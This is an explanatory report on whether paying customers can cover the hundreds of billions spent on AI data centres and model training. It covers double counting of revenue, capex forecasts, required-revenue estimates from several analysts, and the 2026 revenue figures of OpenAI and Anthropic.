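# Whether AI has enough paying customers to justify its data centres and model training

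## Who pays whom in the AI business

Generative AI services write text, draw pictures, produce software and carry out office work on request. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They run on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI data centres and on training, the computation that produces a new AI model. They and their investors expect to recover this money from people and firms that pay to use AI. Economists and investors disagree about whether enough customers will pay enough, partly because they make different forecasts and partly because they count different things as "AI revenue".

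### Where a $20 subscription goes

A programmer might pay $20 a month for an AI coding assistant from a small software company that has no AI model of its own. The assistant sends each request to a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains models and charges the software company for the answer. The developer usually rents the machines that compute the answer from a cloud company. The very large cloud companies that own most AI data centres, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. The cloud company may own its building or lease space in someone else's, and it buys chips from a chip maker, usually Nvidia. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia earned around half of its flagship AI chip revenue in 2023–2025 from the top hyperscalers.

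With invented but plausible sums, the month's payment travels like this:

| Company | Receives | Passes on | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company (the application) | $20 | $12 | $8 |
| Model developer | $12 | $6 | $6 |
| Cloud company | $6 | $4 | $2 |
| Data-centre owner | $1 | – | $1 |
| Chip maker | $3 | – | $3 |
| Total | $42 | | $20 |

All five companies report their sales truthfully, but the total is $42 when the programmer paid only $20, because some of the money is counted more than once. A dollar that ends up with the chip maker appears in the "Receives" column four times. Adding up what each company keeps gives the correct total of $20. The amount a company keeps is not its profit, because it still has to pay its staff, electricity bills and suppliers.

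The first three rows use the proportions from a newsletter article, Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarises an industry study by the research firm Exponential View. In its example, a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, about $60 of that goes to a model developer, and about $30 of the $60 goes to a cloud company. Adding the three payments together gives about $190 of AI revenue, but this counts some of the customer's $100 more than once.

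The size of the error depends on how companies divide the work. If Google sold the same programmer a Gemini subscription and ran it on its own chips in its own data centres, there would be one sale and the "Receives" column would total $20. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that many firms sit at several points of the chain at once, as OpenAI does by researching models, selling them and running a chatbot. The industry's combined sales can therefore rise or fall while customers pay the same amount.

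A business can also buy a developer's model through its cloud provider, which takes a cut of the sale. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that Anthropic records the customer's full payment as revenue and lists the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 and the cut is $20, Anthropic reports $100 of revenue and OpenAI reports $80, though both keep $80. Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice between them explains the $20 billion difference in Mills's title.

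Anyone who wants a total without double counting therefore has to estimate the overlaps. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* subtracts the sales that Microsoft and OpenAI both count, and then the sales that Anthropic counts alongside Amazon and Google. No company publishes the second overlap, so Dubach had to assume its size. Exponential View built financial models of the main companies to estimate how much revenue each one passes on. These are careful guesses, and totals from different analysts will not match.

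### Money that arrives before the customers

The chip maker's $3 in the table is only this customer's share of the cost of chips that the cloud company bought before the programmer signed up, perhaps years before. Azeem Azhar, who founded Exponential View, leaves chip purchases out of the firm's AI revenue total for this reason, as he explains in an interview that excessreturnspod published as *Full Transcript*. Chip purchases are capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. A chip maker's record sales show how much demand the cloud companies expect, but they are weak evidence of how much end customers, the people and organisations that pay to use AI, have paid so far.

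Training raises a similar difficulty. The programmer's $20 pays directly for inference, which is running a finished model to answer a user. Training comes earlier and includes the first long pass over a huge body of text, later tuning, experiments and the generation of artificial practice data. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, treat training as investment in "model capital", an asset like a factory that improves what the company can sell afterwards. They found so little data on how companies divide their computing between training and inference that they assumed an equal split.

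Customers don't buy training runs, so developers pay for them with what remains from earlier sales or with money from investors. *Follow the Money*, a map of the industry by the investment firm Catalyst, divides the outside money entering the AI business into payments from consumers and companies that use AI applications, and investment, which covers venture capital, loans and the profits that hyperscalers earn elsewhere. Only the payments from these users can justify the investment.

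Published totals do not always separate these streams. Azhar's total for Exponential View removes double counting but includes what developers pay cloud companies for training capacity, and some of that is investors' money. This is probably one reason cloud hosting makes up the great bulk of his total but ends up with only $30 of the $100 in the worked example. The sceptical newsletter Where's Your Ed At criticises Microsoft more harshly on similar grounds in *Am I Meant To Be Impressed*, calculating that most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

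Some investors in AI developers are also their suppliers. For example, a chip maker might buy a $10 million stake in a developer, which then spends the $10 million on the chip maker's products. The chip maker records a real sale, but no end customer has paid anything. IDC (2026), a market research company, uses the term circular financing for such deals, in which the same money pays for both the stake and the products. Unlike double counting, which is an error in adding up, circular financing produces genuine sales, but they will stop when the investment stops unless the developer has paying customers by then.

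### How customers pay

Subscriptions are the simplest arrangement. A person pays a fixed monthly or yearly fee, or an employer pays one for each "seat" (one named user). The seller carries the risk of heavy use. If a light user costs a developer $3 a month in computing and a heavy user costs $45, ten customers paying $20 a month bring in $200. Serving them costs $72 if one of the ten is a heavy user and $240 if five are.

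Metered pricing shifts that risk to the buyer. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word, and quote prices per million tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million, a 750-word letter costs one cent. An AI "agent", which works through a long task by itself, uses far more tokens. Business Engineer puts a single question about code at roughly 1,200 tokens and an agent's coding job at more than 4 million, so at the same flat price the question costs about a cent and the job about $42. Real price lists charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes, which would make the agent's job cheaper. Cloud companies also charge by use, per hour of chip time, although large buyers usually negotiate contracts with a minimum spend.

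Payments for AI are harder to identify when the licence is bundled into other software. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, a Bank of Italy study by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), gives the example of Microsoft, which has a licence to use OpenAI's models in its own products. A firm that buys office software with a built-in AI assistant gets one bill, and somebody has to decide how much of it is payment for AI. The hyperscalers also publish no formal split between AI and their ordinary cloud business.

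With advertising, advertisers pay instead of the person using the AI. They pay either to appear beside a chatbot's answers or because AI has made existing advertisements work better. Meta uses a generative model in its advertising system and reports small gains in the share of viewers who respond. Where's Your Ed At objects that Meta has not tied these gains to any revenue figure. This is a fair criticism of how Meta measured the gains, but they could still have increased revenue.

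A household's AI subscription counts directly towards gross domestic product as final consumption. When a car manufacturer buys the same subscription for its staff, statisticians treat it as an intermediate input, like steel, and subtract it from the total. The manufacturer has to recover the fee through lower costs or higher car sales, while the household only has to value the service more than the $20 it pays.

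### Sales, margins and the life of a chip

Booked revenue is the sales a company has recorded over a past period. Run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, takes a recent month or quarter and scales it up to a full year. When a company grows fast, its run-rate can be much higher than its booked revenue. A company whose monthly sales rise by $1 million each month, from $1 million in January to $12 million in December, has booked $78 million for the year, but its December run-rate is $144 million. Both figures are correct, but the run-rate is a projection that assumes no customer leaves.

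Methods of calculating run-rate also vary. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), reported that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds monthly subscription income multiplied by 12. Under that formula, a customer who spends $1 million on a one-off project within the 28 days adds $13 million to the run-rate.

Gross margin is the share of sales left after the direct cost of serving customers. The developer in the table receives $12 and spends $6 on inference, so its gross margin is 50%. Gross margin leaves out the cost of training, so a company can have a healthy gross margin and still lose money. If the developer's model cost $600 million to train, recovering that cost at $6 per monthly payment would take 100 million payments. That is about 8.3 million subscribers for a full year, before paying any salaries, and the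 developer has to collect the money before a newer model makes this one obsolete. These proportions are plausible. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research and future models as on serving its customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an article on the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public.

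Useful life is the number of years over which equipment earns money before it wears out or becomes outdated. A $30,000 chip that lasts six years costs its owner $5,000 a year. If it lasts only three, the cost is $10,000 a year, and an owner who had planned on six has been overstating its profits. The useful life of chips matters more than that of buildings because chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Carpinelli and colleagues write that heat and the arrival of better chips shorten a chip's useful life, while owners can lengthen it by moving old chips to less demanding jobs.

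### The comparison, and three questions inside it

Required revenue is the sales needed to recover an investment and earn a stated return on it. The dispute is whether the number of customers multiplied by what each pays reaches that amount.

A hypothetical data centre costs $600 million including chips, lasts six years, and needs $22 million a year for power and staff. If investors want a 10% annual return, the owner needs about $160 million a year. If $6 of every customer's monthly $20 reaches the data centre, as in the table, each customer contributes $72 a year and the owner needs about 2.2 million of them. Those customers would pay roughly $530 million a year, more than three times what the data centre needs, because the software company and the model developer take their shares first. If the chips last only three years, the owner needs almost 3.7 million customers. Actual estimates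 of the money required are far larger and depend heavily on the same few assumptions.

People who argue about this comparison are often answering different questions, one of which is whether AI is useful. AI can be useful without anyone paying for it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI gives users in the United States many billions of dollars a year in consumer surplus, the benefit to them beyond what they pay, but none of this is revenue for data-centre owners.

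Whether the makers can charge enough depends on willingness to pay, the most a customer would pay for a service before going without it. Suppose a service has a hundred potential customers, of whom ten would pay up to $200 a month, thirty up to $50 and sixty up to $20. The service is worth $4,700 a month to them in total, but a single price of $20, $50 or $200 would bring in only $2,000. No single price collects even half of the benefit, which is why sellers offer several tiers. Competition can reduce revenue much further. If a rival sells an equally good service for $5, the same hundred people pay $500 in total and are better off than before. Electric light became more than 99% cheaper between 1880 and 1920, and most of the gain went to customers.

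*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) argues that hyperscalers and their partner developers can charge low prices now because investors' capital subsidises them, so customers who buy at the current price may not be willing to pay one that covers the full cost.

AI could be useful and profitable to sell and still ruin the investors who paid for the first data centres. Suppose the $600 million data centre attracts only half the customers it needs and takes in $80 million a year. After power and staff, $58 million a year is left, or $348 million over six years, so the original investors lose a large part of their money. If they go bankrupt early and a new owner buys the site for $200 million, the new owner makes a large profit from the same machines and customers.

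Today's investors in AI do not all face the same risk. The chip maker has already been paid. If demand disappoints, who loses money first depends on the contract between the cloud company and the AI developer. Kahn reports that Anthropic owes much of its promised cloud spending even if its customers use little, while many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. These terms protect the cloud companies as long as Anthropic can pay.

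## How much revenue the investment requires

### Capital spending since 2022

The five hyperscalers together spent $155 billion on capital expenditure in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 came to about $755 billion. These figures are from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which took them mainly from annual reports and earnings announcements. Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72.

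| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

No company had published an official forecast for 2027, so the Wachters estimated that year's figures from signed contracts, leases and revenue targets. They use the totals to model how much productivity growth would justify the spending.

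The companies have since raised their plans. In June 2026, Business Today (2026) put the four largest spenders' plans for the year at up to $725 billion, compared with the Wachters' figure of $690 billion for the same four. By September, a Goldman Sachs team led by Ryan Hammond expected the five companies to spend a combined $800 billion in 2026, $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028, according to Eastmoney's *Goldman Expects Hyperscaler AI Capex to Grow More Than 50% Next Year* (2026, in Chinese). On that forecast, annual spending growth falls from almost 100% in 2026 to 12% in 2028.

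The 2026 forecast in the table equals about 2.4% of American GDP. Telecommunications investment, the last comparable boom, peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is loose because the five companies also build abroad. Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world invests in producing oil and natural gas, according to the International Energy Agency, as cited by an industry analyst's Software Strategies Blog.

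Company capex is only a rough measure of AI investment. It includes Amazon's warehouses and every company's offices, so the increase since 2022 is a better guide than the total. The table also omits about $38 billion that the AI developer xAI and four neoclouds spent in 2025, as well as spending by the outside investors who now own many of the buildings hyperscalers use. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes in *Financing the AI Buildout* how Meta sold 80% of Hyperion, a $30 billion data-centre project it had initially owned outright. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside capital will pay for more than half of the $2.9 trillion needed for hyperscalers' computing between 2025 and 2028.

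### The yearly bill for one campus

The revenue required depends on what the assets cost, how long they last, what return investors demand, and how much of each dollar of sales is left after running costs.

An investor who can earn 10% a year elsewhere will pay about 91 cents today for a dollar that arrives in one year, and about 83 cents for a dollar that arrives in two. If an asset brings in the same amount every year for *n* years, and investors demand a yearly return of *r*, the whole stream is worth the yearly amount × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r today. The investment breaks even when that value equals its cost, which gives:

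yearly cash flow needed = cost × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The formula banks use to set mortgage payments also gives the yearly cash flow an investment must generate to meet its hurdle rate, the lowest yearly return at which investors consider a project worth its cost. At a hurdle rate of 10%, a $1,000 machine that lasts three years must generate $402 a year. Dividing that cash flow by the operating margin, the share of sales left after electricity, staff and other running costs, gives the required revenue.

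Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, describes a typical campus to which the formula applies. It draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes use. The buildings cost $11 million per megawatt, or $2.2 billion, and substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. He assigns 70% of the capacity to AI chips, and computing equipment for that share costs $40 million per megawatt, or $5.6 billion. The campus costs $8.2 billion in total, about two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

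Suppose the equipment lasts six years, the buildings and power supply last 20, and investors want 10%. The equipment has to earn $1.29 billion a year and the rest $0.31 billion, about $1.6 billion together. With a 50% margin, the campus needs sales of about $3.2 billion a year. Other assumptions change the answer a great deal:

| Equipment life | Margin | Cash flow needed per year | Revenue needed per year |
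|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 50% | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 6 years | one-third | $1.6 billion | $4.8 billion |
| 3 years | 50% | $2.6 billion | $5.1 billion |
| 3 years | one-third | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion |

Most of the required revenue covers the cost of soon having to replace the chips, so the life of the equipment matters more than the hurdle rate. In the first row, halving the equipment's life adds 61% to the required revenue, while raising the hurdle rate from 10% to 15% adds about 19%. The life of the buildings has little effect. If they last 30 years instead of 20, the campus needs only about $60 million a year less.

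The formula also assumes, optimistically, that the campus earns the same amount every year. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so the price customers will pay to use an older chip tends to fall. If the equipment's earnings fell by 20% a year, the campus would need to earn about $4.6 billion in its first year to give investors the same 10% return, and a slow start would be much harder to make up later.

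### From one campus to American capacity

Van Nieuwerburgh has applied this kind of calculation to the whole United States. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) describes the October version of his model. In it, companies invest nearly $9 trillion from 2025 through 2032 and bring 188 gigawatts of new capacity into operation, equal to 940 of the campuses above. These figures allow for some announced projects being cancelled or downsized. To earn a 10% return before any borrowing, with a 50% margin and a six-year equipment life, that capacity would need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year once it is running normally. That figure is not a forecast of sales in 2032.

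The campus calculation gives nearly the same result. It requires about 39 cents of yearly revenue for each dollar invested, or $3.5 trillion on $9 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate is similarly sensitive to its assumptions, with the required revenue rising to $5.38 trillion with a one-third margin and to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years.

The estimate therefore depends on its inputs, and the amount of building is one of the least certain. In his March paper, Van Nieuwerburgh assumed that all announced and planned developments would be built, which gave 200 gigawatts of capacity and $8.2 trillion of investment, compared with about 50 gigawatts already installed. He calculated that this would average 2.8% of GDP a year, compared with about 2.4% for American railway building between 1865 and 1890. A September version estimated $10.3 trillion of investment and $3.725 trillion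 of required revenue. The totals have moved up and down by more than a trillion dollars within a year, and companies can still cancel much of what they have announced.

Nobody can observe the 50% margin either, because no AI data centre has yet reached the mature state that the model describes. Current prices are a poor guide because computing capacity is scarce. Van Nieuwerburgh himself writes that today's shortage "can support attractive pricing", but that it does not show what prices will be once the sites under construction have opened.

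### Multiples of capital spending

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, uses a much simpler method. He doubles Nvidia's expected yearly data-centre sales, because chips make up about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubles the result again so that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product can together keep a 50% margin. The required revenue came to $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024, $840 billion in June 2025 and $1.5 trillion in July 2026, when he published *AI's $1.5T Question*.

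Most forecasts put hyperscalers' data-centre capex at around $750 billion in 2026, and doubling that also gives $1.5 trillion. The figure may already be low. Nvidia reported $89 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended in July, according to Software Strategies Blog. Multiplying that by four to get a yearly figure, then doubling it twice, gives $1.42 trillion, and Cahn's rule uses the last quarter of the year, when sales should be higher. Cahn also expects the Nvidia method to increasingly underestimate the revenue required, because it leaves out the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves and because memory prices have risen sharply.

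Cahn's $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capex must bring in over its whole life, though people often quote it as a yearly requirement. He puts the total for all the spending since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 at about $3 trillion. The $1.5 trillion becomes a yearly requirement only if the spending continues. If hyperscalers spent $750 billion every year on equipment that lasted five years, they would eventually have five years' worth of it working at once. Each year's purchases would have to bring in a fifth of their $1.5 trillion annually, so customers would have to pay $1.5 trillion a year in total.

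Cahn's rule is simple but lenient, because it includes no separate return for investors while their money is tied up. Any profit has to come out of the half of sales that also pays for electricity, staff and software. For the $8.2 billion campus, the rule requires $16.4 billion of lifetime revenue, the same as the formula gives with a 0% return and a 50% margin. With a 10% return, the campus needs about $27.6 billion over the lives of its equipment and buildings.

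The consulting firm Bain & Company gives a far larger figure. It estimates that yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, and that AI services would need more than $6 trillion in yearly sales to pay for it (Cooter, 2026, *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*). Bain's own publication, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), concludes that AI must create new sources of growth as well as raise productivity.

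Bain's two totals imply that companies can afford to spend a quarter of their sales on infrastructure. Under Cahn's rule they could spend half, so the same spending would require $3 trillion in sales. A fixed ratio of capex to sales suits an industry that is replacing worn-out equipment at a steady pace. It overstates the sales needed in an industry that is still growing, because much of what companies build in 2031 would serve customers who arrive later. If spending fell after the main building phase, the required $6 trillion in sales would fall too.

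### What has to arrive by 2030

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, calculates that data-centre owners worldwide need a total of $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. It expects at most $3.6 trillion of AI revenue attributable to those data centres, as Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*. That leaves a shortfall of at least $4.9 trillion.

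Other figures from the same analysis seem to contradict this. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, writes that Gartner expects revenue from AI software, services and consumer products to reach $4.4 trillion by 2030, and that companies will book no more than 30% of it against the infrastructure. Thirty per cent of $4.4 trillion is $1.3 trillion, well below $3.6 trillion. The figures could be consistent if $4.4 trillion is revenue for 2030 alone and $3.6 trillion is a total over several years. At a 30% share, that total would require about $12 trillion of AI sales through 2030. Sales would have to be almost $0.9 trillion in 2026 and grow by half every year, so Gartner must be counting AI revenue very broadly.

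The $8.5 trillion is puzzling for a different reason. According to Hong, Gartner forecasts $7.5 trillion of capital spending from 2025 through 2030, and the remaining $1 trillion is too little to cover electricity, interest and a 12% return on such a large sum. The model probably leaves part of the later spending to be recovered after 2030, as it should, since a chip bought in 2030 could still be working in 2035.

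Gartner says that more than $3.5 trillion of assets could be at risk of a write-down by the end of 2030, meaning that owners would have to record them as worth less than they paid. It also expects over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by then. But it allows for the 12% return to arrive as early as the end of 2032. Cooter reads Gartner and Bain as saying that much of the investment will never make a return, which goes further than Gartner's forecast.

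Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, estimated a lower revenue requirement in September 2026 and thinks the industry can meet it. Its internet analysts, led by Eric Sheridan, counted only the $1.73 trillion that six companies will spend on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. These are the five hyperscalers and the rocket company SpaceX, which also sells AI computing capacity. Goldman calculates that they need about $1.42 trillion of revenue in total from 2028 through 2030 to earn a 15% return on that spending. Zhao Ying's *Goldman's Estimate: How to Fill the "Capital Gap" in AI's Second Phase* (2026, in Chinese), from the financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the method.

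The calculation starts from a cost of $42 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion, so $1.73 trillion buys about 41 gigawatts. Equipment makes up 70% of the cost and lasts five years, while land and buildings make up the other 30% and last 15, so depreciation is $276 billion a year. Running the sites costs $0.84 billion per gigawatt each year, or about $34 billion in total. The return on the investment adds $164 billion before tax, which brings the required revenue to about $474 billion a year, or $1.42 trillion over three years. This is less than the $1.73 trillion of spending only because the assets keep earning after 2030.

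Goldman calculates its 15% on $863 billion, the average of the two years' spending, although the companies will have spent twice that. This makes little difference to the result, because the equipment will have lost about half its value by 2029. Putting Goldman's other inputs into the campus formula gives $484 billion a year before tax, only slightly more than Goldman's own figure.

Chip life is a more serious weakness. If equipment lasted three years, depreciation would rise by about $160 billion a year and the revenue required over three years would be about $1.9 trillion. Goldman's own estimates range from about $0.9 trillion for no return to $1.89 trillion for a 30% return, as Zhang Yaqi notes in *AI Capex Heads for $1.7 Trillion* (2026, in Chinese). The low end is consistent with the estimate by Hammond's team that the five hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to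 break even.

Goldman is optimistic mainly because of the orders that cloud companies have received. At the end of June 2026, customers had committed to buy $1.69 trillion of services from the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 152% more than a year earlier. The three companies' share of the required revenue is about $1 trillion, equal to 59% of these orders. Amazon's management says that servers and network equipment pay for themselves in about three years and last five or six. Morgan Stanley assumes that a gigawatt of rented chips brings in $22.9 billion a year, about twice the $11.6 billion that Goldman considers necessary. Goldman accepts that some investments will pay better than others, but expects good returns overall on spending in the next 18 months, according to JRJ's *Goldman Calculates AI's Big Computing Bet* (2026, in Chinese).

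The order books are weaker evidence than they appear because they include commitments unrelated to cloud services, and a large part comes from a few AI developers that depend on investors for the money to pay. Morgan Stanley's prices reflect a shortage. Goldman also leaves out leases and other commitments not on the companies' balance sheets, which Zhao estimates at about $3 trillion across the industry. Goldman rates the companies' shares a "buy".

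Goldman expects the six companies to invest a further $4.14 trillion from 2028 through 2030, but it deferred its analysis of that spending. Zhao applies the same ratio of revenue to spending and gets another $3.4 trillion of required revenue.

### The estimates on one scale

| Source | Revenue needed | Spending it pays for | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cahn, Sequoia Capital | $1.5 trillion over the assets' life | One year of hyperscaler capex, about $750 billion | Not separate |
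| Van Nieuwerburgh, Columbia | $3.55 trillion a year | Nearly $9 trillion in the US, 2025–2032 | 10% |
| Bain | Over $6 trillion a year by 2031 | Up to $1.5 trillion a year | Not stated |
| Gartner | $8.5 trillion in total through 2030 | $7.5 trillion worldwide, 2025–2030 | 12% |
| Goldman Sachs | $1.42 trillion in total, 2028–2030 | $1.73 trillion by six US companies, 2026–2027 | 15% |

The largest estimate in the table is six times the smallest, mostly because the estimates cover different things. Goldman's estimate works out to about 27 cents of revenue a year per dollar invested, and Van Nieuwerburgh's to 39 cents. Cahn's $2 of revenue per dollar invested comes to 33 cents a year if the assets last six years. Bain's $6 trillion is the outlier, at about 80 cents per dollar of the spending Gartner forecasts.

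Goldman requires a higher return than Van Nieuwerburgh but arrives at a lower revenue figure because it assumes much lower running costs. In its calculation, a data centre spends about 7% of its revenue on electricity, staff and maintenance, which leaves 93% for the assets, taxes and profit. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes that 50% is left. With his margin, Goldman's six companies would need about $880 billion a year in revenue instead of $474 billion. Neither margin is obviously wrong, because renting out machines costs little beyond the machines themselves, while a company that also develops and sells AI services must pay researchers and salespeople.

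Goldman's $474 billion is what the owners of the machines must receive, and the people who use AI pay more than that. In Exponential View's example, $30 of a customer's $100 reached the cloud company, and Gartner's ceiling is also 30%. At that share, end customers would have to pay almost $1.6 trillion a year to provide the $474 billion. The true figure is probably lower, because Google keeps the whole price of a Gemini subscription, Meta earns its return through advertising, and some of the cloud companies' revenue is investors' money that AI developers spend on training.

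The figures also cover different areas. Van Nieuwerburgh counts data centres in the United States, but their customers can be anywhere, so his $3.55 trillion would not have to come from Americans alone. Gartner's spending figures cover the world, while the hyperscaler figures cover American companies that build in many countries.

Forecasts of the spending vary just as widely. Hong reports that Gartner expects yearly AI capex to approach $2 trillion by 2030, while Software Strategies Blog lists $3.8 trillion from Citi for AI-related capex and more than $3 trillion from the research firm Dell'Oro for data centres. In June, Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center Financing* (2026) put hyperscaler spending at $5.3 trillion by 2030. By September, the bank's forecast for 2026 through 2030 was $5.9 trillion. In *Tracking Trillions* (2026), from the bank's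 research institute, Lee and Greenbaum argue that the size of the investment depends on a few assumptions, and that people who debate whether demand will justify it tend to treat that size as fixed.

Most of the spending in the larger estimates has not happened yet. If customers do not appear, companies will cancel projects, and the required revenue will fall. The smaller amount of revenue needed to cover what companies have already bought is harder to reduce. Goldman counts $633 billion of AI capex from 2023 through 2025, and Hammond forecasts another $800 billion for 2026. If each dollar of capex requires 27 to 39 cents of revenue a year, that $1.4 trillion requires roughly $390 billion to $560 billion a year for as long as the equipment lasts.

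## How much customers pay today

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run-rate of about $130 billion a year in autumn 2026, compared with the roughly $390 billion to $560 billion a year that AI equipment bought through 2026 has to earn. Other sellers' AI income is harder to estimate, and the $130 billion combines figures that the two companies calculate differently.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

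On 29 September 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, Mills put the figure at $50 billion. The difference came from how the revenue was counted. OpenAI had given investors a figure calculated by Anthropic's method, which counts cloud partners' sales in full, so that they could compare the two companies. By OpenAI's own method, its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report published by KSL.

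The correction is poor evidence that AI companies' businesses were weaker than their leaders had claimed, although *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people took it as an admission of this. Customers were paying the $20 billion either way, and the correction only settled whose revenue it was. The right figure for valuing OpenAI is $50 billion, but a total of what customers pay for AI should start nearer $70 billion, because firms that buy OpenAI's models through a cloud company also pay for that company's share.

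OpenAI's booked sales are lower than either figure. They reached $10 billion in the third quarter, up from about $6.7 billion in the second, according to Ifeng's *OpenAI's Quarterly Revenue Reaches $10 Billion for the First Time* (2026, in Chinese). Four quarters at that level would total $40 billion. The September run-rate is higher because sales rose during the quarter.

The adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, though it fell from 150% to 109% of sales. Sales grew by $3.3 billion over the quarter and costs, excluding share-based pay, by about $4.1 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". *OpenAI's Quarterly Revenue Jumps Nearly 50% to $10 Billion, but Losses Still Widen* (JRJ, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the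 adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of share-based pay, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion.

OpenAI's run-rate appears to have barely changed since September, which is more worrying for the company than the correction. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). When Fortune reported on the figures in December, OpenAI described its revenue as "rapidly growing". That can be true even if sales have been flat since September, because sales at the September rate through December would bring in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third. The figures are also rounded, so the run-rate could have risen by a billion or two without the change showing.

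OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and businesses now bring in about half of its revenue. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter. If that refers to the whole quarter's sales, businesses supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. Advertising revenue is still small, with a run-rate of $1 billion in August.

### Anthropic's $81 billion

Anthropic's figures are better documented because it has filed accounts with the US securities regulator. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to an amended prospectus cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That quarter's revenue was almost four times the total for 2025.

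| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest run-rate | About $50 billion (end of November) | About $81 billion (31 October) |
| Booked sales, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Booked sales, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Booked sales, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | –$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
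| Sales through cloud partners | Own share only, in some cases | Customer's full payment |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $30 billion by early April 2026 and $47 billion in May, according to company statements that Willison collected. In July, David Cahn of Sequoia repeated a rumour that it had reached $60 billion. A source told Reuters that it had topped $65 billion by the end of that month (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). By October 31 it was $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

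Anthropic's growth was uneven. Booked sales rose 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Third-quarter sales, multiplied by four, come to $68 billion. Since the run-rate was already above $65 billion at the end of July, it can't have risen much in August and September, and most of the climb to $81 billion must have come in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown to rivals' better models and possibly the season, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The October figure supports his forecast so far. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time.

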